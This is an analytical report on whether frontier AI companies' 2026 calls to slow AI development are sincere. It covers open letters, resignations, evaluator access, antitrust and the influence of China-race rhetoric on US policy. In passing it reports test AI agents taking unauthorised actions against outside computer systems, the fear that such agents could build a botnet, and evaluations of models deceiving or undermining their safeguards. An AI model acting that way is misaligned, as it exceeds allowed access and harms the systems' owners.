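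Some people doubted the companies from the start. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic gave few details. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. He thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued the same week that decisions about the pace "should not be left to any one lab".

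### The July letter

Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing took unauthorised actions against real organisations' computer systems. On 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). "Pacing" here means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The letter soon had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

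The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control them. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

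The AI workers wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to confirm that everyone had done so, but they did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The letter was weak evidence that its signers and the companies meant what they said. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Their employees therefore risked little by signing. A company could also have endorsed the letter without meaning it, because the signers were asking the government to do the work. Meta's employees may have risked more, since Zuckerberg publicly opposed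 a coordinated slowdown in September.

The letter was more useful for coordination. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. A researcher at Google may be worried about the pace but assume that OpenAI's researchers are not. Once they have all signed the letter, each knows that they are all worried, and knows that the others know it too. If the companies face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the others to, this shared knowledge makes restraint more likely, even though the signers gave up nothing by signing.

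### A resignation and two admissions

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he said he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust any rival to be as careful.

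According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon considered the safety work at both companies inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

Two of his colleagues who stayed then publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within ten years. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that researchers had only methods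 that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

Coxon sacrificed the most of the three, since he gave up his job and his career in the industry, and anyone could see that he had left. His resignation is strong evidence that he believed what he wrote, but only indirect evidence about the executives he described.

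The admissions by Hubinger and Marks reveal more about the company. Hubinger said that Anthropic did not know how to control what it was trying to build, and he said it while the company was preparing to sell shares. A company using danger to advertise would have kept quiet about that. Anthropic's reputation for candour may mean that admissions harm it less than they would harm Meta, but a company protecting such a reputation would more naturally admit to a problem it had already solved.

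Their statements show that senior people at Anthropic were afraid. Nolan notes that the typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of AI, so Hubinger's figure was not unusual. Neither the survey nor the statements show whether a company will slow down because its senior people are afraid.

### Amodei's plan

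Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation. The second was that this process, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

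His other reason was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers. The agents did little damage, but Amodei argued that a more capable group with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every company should behave as if its own agents had caused the incident.

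Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one. He said the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so safety researchers would have had little to study. He compared safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models had faults worth studying, and he believed even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

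He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its promises.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

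The evaluator step was the only one Anthropic could take alone, and Amodei committed the company to it immediately. That step does not slow anything down, because an evaluator can confirm that a company has delayed a model, but somebody still has to decide on the delay. Amodei left the limits on speed to the steps that depend on other companies and governments. This matches Anthropic's decision in February to stop promising to pause alone.

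A promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of a company until everyone else agrees. A company that didn't want to slow down could safely make that promise if it expected the government to refuse, and President Trump did reject the idea two days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Amodei's offer alone is therefore weak evidence of his sincerity, and what Anthropic did to bring the conditions about is better evidence.

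### How other leaders answered

Altman backed the proposal and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access. He wrote that AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that no competitive pressure on America could justify recklessness. Days earlier, OpenAI had said it would support international ways of "determining when and how development should slow or stop". These answers and most of those below come from Huamani's (2026) Associated Press round-up, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*.

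Musk reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right". Musk had suggested that summer that competitors get a week or two to examine each new model, since they know how to find its faults and have a reason to report them. Hassabis called the direction correct but said "the details need working through". He had already proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and evaluators but objected to a handful of companies controlling the process.

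Jensen Huang disagreed, arguing that each company should take the time it needs to release something customers will value. He said new laws were unnecessary because "the market forces are already there." *Anthropic CEO renews call for AI slowdown as Nvidia's urges acceleration* (Abril, 2026) contrasts his position with that of Anthropic's CEO. Zuckerberg argued similarly that companies already face "significant liability" and can each set a safe pace. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, but whatever Huang's motive, his argument has a weakness, because the summer's incidents began in the companies' own tests, where pressure from customers has little effect.

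David Sacks replied that the companies were already free to slow down. Legally he was right, because no law requires Anthropic to train a new model. Amodei's defence is that a company that slows down alone loses its place to a less careful one. This explains why Anthropic would not stop for a year, but not why it could not stop for a few weeks, which proved possible in November.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objected that Amodei should not be the person who sets the pace. This is a good objection even if Amodei is entirely sincere. Nobody elected him, and he would be choosing how long other people wait for medicines and how much danger they face. Nadella's answer and OpenAI's June statement raised the same concern. Amodei accepts part of it, since he wants legislation and wrote that society must have a say. But he wrote the first draft of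 the rules on the assumption that companies like his will carry on.

### The antitrust problem

American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release no new models for six months, their customers would be left with older products, and neither company would need to cut prices to compete with the other's new models. A good motive is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

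Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown" (2026).

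To win, the subscribers would have to show that the companies really agreed to hold back. The companies' best defence is that they kept competing as hard as before, which is also what critics who doubt their sincerity say.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to an agreement between companies to slow down. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. But a company can still decide by itself to delay a model, let evaluators in or lobby for a legal limit, so blaming antitrust law for a failure to do these things would be an excuse.

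### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic acted on its promise quickly. On 18 September, it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it was partnering with the consulting firm Accenture and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. A month later, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to METR, the nonprofit that had advised it on its first safety policy.

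OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot for four groups (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Goodfire will look inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their own safeguards (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

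The terms differ considerably. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which the Ukrainian site InternetUA summarises, with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, data and records for agreed questions |
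| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Free discussion only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, and METR may criticise the removals | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence, though not because a finding is unfavourable |

The evaluators got less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice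 of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

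A company that only wanted good publicity would choose an arrangement like OpenAI's, which brings in respected names but lets the company control what they see. A cautious company trying something new might do the same, so the arrangement doesn't prove bad faith. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, which gives outsiders a way to tell the two motives apart.

Anthropic's arrangement is a stronger signal. The main risk to the company is that six people who do not work for it can now publish what they find there. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies' employees, the group shares a building with some of them, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

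METR has nevertheless embarrassed Anthropic. In October it reviewed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" ("Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report", 2026). In November another METR report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, led to calls for new regulation. Gyges is right, though, that METR lacks authority, since it can tell the public that a model is dangerous but cannot stop Anthropic from training it.

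### What the companies built in the meantime

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training to investigate the summer's incidents. The pauses delayed their work, but a company that cared only about lawsuits would also stop to find out why its software had attacked someone. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time.

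Companies kept releasing new models through the autumn. In late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, five points above the previous record, according to Epoch AI's "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it by 17 November. The best score on this index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's five-point gain equalled more than four months of progress at that rate.

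The releases do not contradict what Amodei wrote in September, because he said that progress would still seem fast, and the companies had probably begun work on these models before then. But the public saw no sign of a slowdown in the two months after the companies' leaders backed one.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the center's "AISN #86" (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, along with people who want AI development to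 go faster, according to The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (2026).

The list is broad, which makes it harder to dismiss as the view of one camp but also harder to interpret. Someone who thinks AI is about to kill everyone and someone who thinks Anthropic exaggerates can both sign that sentence. The charge concerns what Anthropic does, so it could be correct even if everyone at the company is sincere. Coxon made much the same accusation while insisting that his former colleagues understood the danger.

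### Six weeks and fourteen days

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's first voluntary limits on speed. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

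He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. On Epoch's index, six weeks of average progress is about 1.6 points, a third of what Fable 5.2 had just added. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), though they had been moving sharply for other reasons too.

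The delay is the clearest sacrifice of speed that any company made that autumn, but outsiders cannot easily check it. Anthropic had not previously published a start date for the training, and a company that was behind schedule could describe its lateness as caution. METR's team could find out whether the delay was deliberate. If METR publicly confirmed that it was, the delay would be much better evidence that Anthropic means its warnings.

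Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He supposed that Anthropic is six model generations away from a system it can no longer stop. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, while the legal version would add 12 to 18 months. The legal total is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk, so by Amodei's own standard the voluntary wait is far too short. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working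 with the previous model while they wait.

The 14-day wait is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic means its warnings. Anthropic gives up little by waiting and can end the experiment whenever it likes, and a company that wanted only a good headline could do the same. The experiment does let evaluators and engineers find out how to define and check such a rule before a legislature has to write one.

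Anthropic's position on legislation is better evidence of whether it means its warnings. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can add to, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him on both points with approval. A company using fear to win protection would instead ask for one federal rule that overrides stricter state laws and gives immunity to anyone who complies with it.

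Amodei also offers a partial answer to the charge that Anthropic is racing towards the thing it fears. He describes AI's contribution to AI research as a spectrum, from writing routine code to building successor models without people understanding or intervening. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go as far as the latter. But the distinction helps only if somebody sets a limit along that spectrum and enforces it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers "woefully inadequate".

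### Why not stop alone?

Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Anthropic would give up more by stopping than by sending any other signal that it means its warnings, and nobody could mistake stopping for marketing.

Anthropic's refusal to stop is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. A cynical company that wanted the money would refuse, but so would a sincere company that expected its rivals to carry on and believed that leaving would make the outcome worse. An outsider cannot tell the two apart from the refusal alone, although people who think a sincere company should stop can still argue that its reasoning is wrong. Amodei says that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think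 otherwise.

They would behave differently if slowing down became possible on equal terms. A waiting period for models with "significantly greater capabilities" would most slow whichever company had the best model. If a bill with a 60-day wait reaches Congress while Anthropic is ahead, Anthropic will have to decide whether to lobby for a rule that slows it more than its competitors.

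## What race talk has done to law and policy

Any bill to slow the frontier AI companies will meet the objection that it helps China. Companies have raised this objection to regulation since Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in 2018, and they have also cited competition with China when asking for data centres and defence contracts. They clearly use the argument, but it is much harder to show that it has changed what governments do.

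When a company's submission and a government document share wording, as critics often point out, either side may have copied the other. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Two months later, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records in its footnotes, Google wrote to the White House to welcome that goal in the same words. Someone who compared only Google's letter with the finished plan might wrongly conclude that officials had copied Google.

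Four other kinds of evidence are more useful:

- **Timing:** a company asks for something specific before any official has proposed it.
- **Access:** the people making the argument speak to the person who decides, shortly before the decision.
- **Testimony:** officials explain what persuaded them.
- **Defeats:** the industry makes the argument and loses, which shows where it stops working.

Even when a company clearly gets what it wants, money may have helped more than the China argument. Trump's inauguration fund raised $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

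Some testimony suggests that race talk sways policymakers. Andreessen has said that when he brings up China, policymakers who favoured regulation start to say "we need to beat the Chinese", according to Responsible Statecraft. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Neither is an official describing their own decision. Axios came closer to an official account in January 2025, when it reported that every background conversation with President Biden's senior team "came back to China".

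"When the Chips are Down" (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, is the study most directly relevant to this question. It finds that the industry used the story of a race to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. It also finds that the story continued from Biden's presidency to Trump's while the policy it was used to justify reversed, from keeping chips from China to removing rules and selling American technology as widely as possible. One of the four sets out much of the study in Transformer.

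Each administration also had its own circle of advisers. Biden's officials drew on CSET and RAND, both of which received money from Open Philanthropy. Trump appointed Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's investment firm, and Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale AI. These ties are good evidence of access but weaker evidence of persuasion, because presidents tend to appoint people who already agree with them.

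The four also argue that race talk crowds out cooperation with China. In the spring of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". But his rhetoric evidently did not rule out negotiation, since the Wall Street Journal reported at about the same time that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading for the Americans.

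### Chip controls: one story, opposite requests

The first broad controls on chip sales to China, in October 2022, suggest that belief in a race can shape policy, but not that the belief came from AI companies. Nvidia stood to lose sales, and ChatGPT had not yet come out. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford.

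Three weeks before the rules came out, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He was speaking at a summit held by Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. Schmidt's circle and Sullivan's were plainly close, but it isn't clear from the speech who had persuaded whom.

Washington has changed course several times since then:

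- **October 2023:** The Biden administration extended the controls to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just below the first limits.
- **January 2025:** In its last days, it issued a rule limiting chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May.
- **April 2025:** The Trump administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The requirement left Nvidia with what Jin and colleagues describe as a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock.
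- **July 2025:** The administration agreed to let H20 sales resume.
- **December 2025:** Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.
- **November 2026:** A new rule required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access" (2026).

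Anthropic and Nvidia both cited the race, Anthropic to argue for tighter controls and Nvidia to argue for looser ones. Because the same premise supports both requests, it cannot explain why officials chose one over the other in a given month.

Other explanations fit the reversals better. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the turn towards exports partly to American technology companies seeking profits abroad and partly to signs that the controls had spurred Chinese innovation. The government's share of the H200 revenue also gave it a reason unrelated to a race to approve the sales. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved like a government in a race.

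The November 2026 rule matches Anthropic's request in May that Washington stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres. But the House of Representatives had already passed a bill in September 2024 to close the same loophole, so the timing does not show that Anthropic's request led to the rule.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive AI models test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions before release. Transformer reports that Andreessen's firm paid for a campaign website that urged Californians to lobby against the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

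Newsom's veto message does not mention China. He objected that the bill judged models by their cost and size instead of by how people used them. Small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also worried that the bill could curtail innovation, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he maintained that the state had a role in regulating AI's national security risks.

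Newsom may have had reasons that he left out of his public letter, so it does not prove that the China argument had no effect. But a simpler explanation is that the companies were threatening a Californian industry and its tax revenue, which matter more directly to a governor than the balance of power in Asia. A year later Newsom signed a narrower safety law, SB 53, although the industry was still warning about China. That year the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements about the AI race, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

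### What companies asked for in the AI Action Plan

In early 2025, the White House invited comments on the plan it published that July. According to Transformer, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. Google described a "global AI competition", and Anthropic supported the effort to strengthen American "dominance". The table compares their main requests with the plan, which is a list of recommendations to federal agencies, not a law.

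| Request in March 2025 | Who made it | Result in the July plan |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more electricity for data centres | All three | Granted |
| More use of AI by federal agencies | All three | Granted |
| Help with selling American AI to allies | OpenAI | Granted, as export packages running from chips to applications |
| Government testing of powerful models for security risks | Anthropic | Granted, without a duty on companies to submit models |
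| Tighter chip controls on China | Anthropic | Partly granted: better enforcement and new limits on chipmaking parts, but no ban on the H20 |
| Federal law to override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Mostly refused: agencies may hold back AI funding from states with burdensome rules |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Google | Left out, though Trump spoke in favour of it at the launch |

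OpenAI gave the same reason for all its requests, but only some succeeded, so the reason cannot explain which ones did. The successful requests were mostly for things the administration already favoured and agencies could begin without Congress. The unsuccessful ones needed a new law or faced organised opponents, such as publishers, musicians and state governments.

Race talk may be more effective at winning government support for AI than at removing rules. The AI Now Institute describes a rapid move towards state support for large-scale AI, and says the industry also uses the race to argue against antitrust and privacy rules. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after the national commission had called for a fivefold increase. Such spending takes less persuasion because its recipients welcome it and few organised groups oppose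 it.

### Overriding state laws

The industry's clearest defeat came over pre-emption, the use of a federal law or order to override state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate champion, had said the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

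On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it once he knew he had lost, so the margin overstates the opposition. But Republican governors and state attorneys general had opposed the measure, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee would not give up state protections for children and musicians. These politicians took the rivalry with China seriously but did not accept that it required them to give up their states' laws.

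The White House then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed an order on state AI rules, creating an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. By June 2026 the department had joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That month, members of both parties released a draft bill that would temporarily override certain state laws and create federal rules.

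An executive order cannot by itself cancel state laws, though a court can strike down a particular one. Congress remained deadlocked, and CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that in September some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. Race talk kept pre-emption on the agenda for more than a year after the Senate vote, but did not produce a majority for it.

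### The order Trump postponed

A decision in May 2026 is the best evidence that the China argument can change policy. After Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do to computer systems, officials drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Most of it dealt with the government's own defences, but one section proposed a voluntary system in which companies could give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. The draft stated that this section did not authorise compulsory licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

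The White House invited company leaders to a signing on Thursday 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He added that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

The rest of the story depends largely on unnamed sources. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still advised the president, called Trump that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who told reporters that Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody" and had "derailed it". Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Officials had thought he supported the order until he began raising concerns the night before.

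Accounts of the other calls conflict. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Musk and Zuckerberg had spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and The Washington Post reported that they had helped change his mind. Musk called this false and wrote that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said Zuckerberg, too, spoke to Trump only afterwards, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Sacks's call is therefore much better established than any influence from Musk or Zuckerberg.

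The timing, the access and Trump's own explanation all suggest that the China argument led him to delay the order. But a source told Axios that Trump delayed it mainly because he "just hates regulation", and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". If that is right, China gave Trump a respectable reason for a decision he was already inclined to make, and Sacks could have persuaded him by talking only about the burden of regulation.

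The effect was also modest. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the leaked draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences. The final order added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted, and it cut the maximum period of government access before other trusted partners from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

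Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the shorter window and keeping the system voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory. The May draft was already voluntary, though, so the visible results of the last-minute campaign were a 12-day delay and up to 60 fewer days of early access.

A 90-day wait before a model's release would probably damage America's lead less than the number of days suggests, because it need not delay the research behind the model. A company could keep using the model internally and training its successor while the government looked for dangerous flaws. Chinese developers who learn by copying the outputs of American models would also have to wait longer for access. Supporters of the postponement still had a case. Even Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the order, accept that a 90-day wait is a serious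 drawback in a fast-moving field, and that government testers might struggle when companies release six models in three months.

Trump repeated this argument in September, when Amodei and Altman were calling for a slowdown. He played down the need for checks on AI and said he did not want to give China an edge, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

### Money in the 2026 elections

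Companies also tried to influence which legislators were elected. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million to back candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two funds for state politics. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, part of a network that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

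The industry's money did badly in competitive races, where it had the most chance of making a difference. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $250 million in spending by cryptocurrency and AI funds. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the vote. The funds had spent $74.7 million on the races they lost and $28.3 million on those they won. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that the AI funds also lost their biggest bet of the general election, and that most of the Republicans they backed were defeated. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

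That verdict comes from a rival and is overstated. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' anger about data centres, a separate issue from China, also affected key races. White's totals include cryptocurrency money, so they do not show Leading the Future's record on its own.

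*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the funds won every election in which their candidate was already safe. A donation cannot change the result in a safe seat, but it may make the winner more willing to take the donor's call. By late October, the AI funds were already changing tactics because of hostility from voters in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The elections show that money could not overcome a bad year, but they are a poor test of whether voters or legislators believe in the AI race.

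### Would fewer rules win the race?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, accepts for the sake of argument that America must compete with China and examines whether deregulation would help. The belief that it would, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by moving faster will last, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that the extra speed makes the country safer on balance.

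Abiri rejects all of them. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so speeding up temporarily brings little advantage. Clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. An AI system without safeguards gives terrorists and hostile governments the same dangerous abilities it gives everyone else. If each country drops its rules for fear of the other, both become less safe.

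The third point is the most persuasive, because a stolen or misused American model can harm Americans whoever is ahead. The first is less secure. If America leads by only a few months, a three-month delay from regulation matters more than it would with a five-year lead. Abiri also needs to show that no policy could make the lead last, and Anthropic disputes that. On the second, Abiri writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", which gives regulation far too much credit. AI investment has also been heaviest in the United States, where rules are comparatively light.

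China's conduct supports Abiri's argument more strongly. In 2023 Beijing removed a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, which some scholars see as a concession to competition, but it kept compulsory security assessments and algorithm registration. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leading American companies under those rules, so a voluntary 30- or 90-day review seems unlikely to make America lose the race.

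Abiri's account of why the belief spread is weaker, because it relies heavily on quotations in which companies and officials say similar things. Officials had their own security reasons to believe it, and they could read about the Chinese army's plans for AI without relying on OpenAI. This objection is strong for the 2022 chip controls, which went against the interests of America's most important chip company. Abiri partly concedes the point, placing national security concerns "and not only commercial interests" at the heart of the race story.

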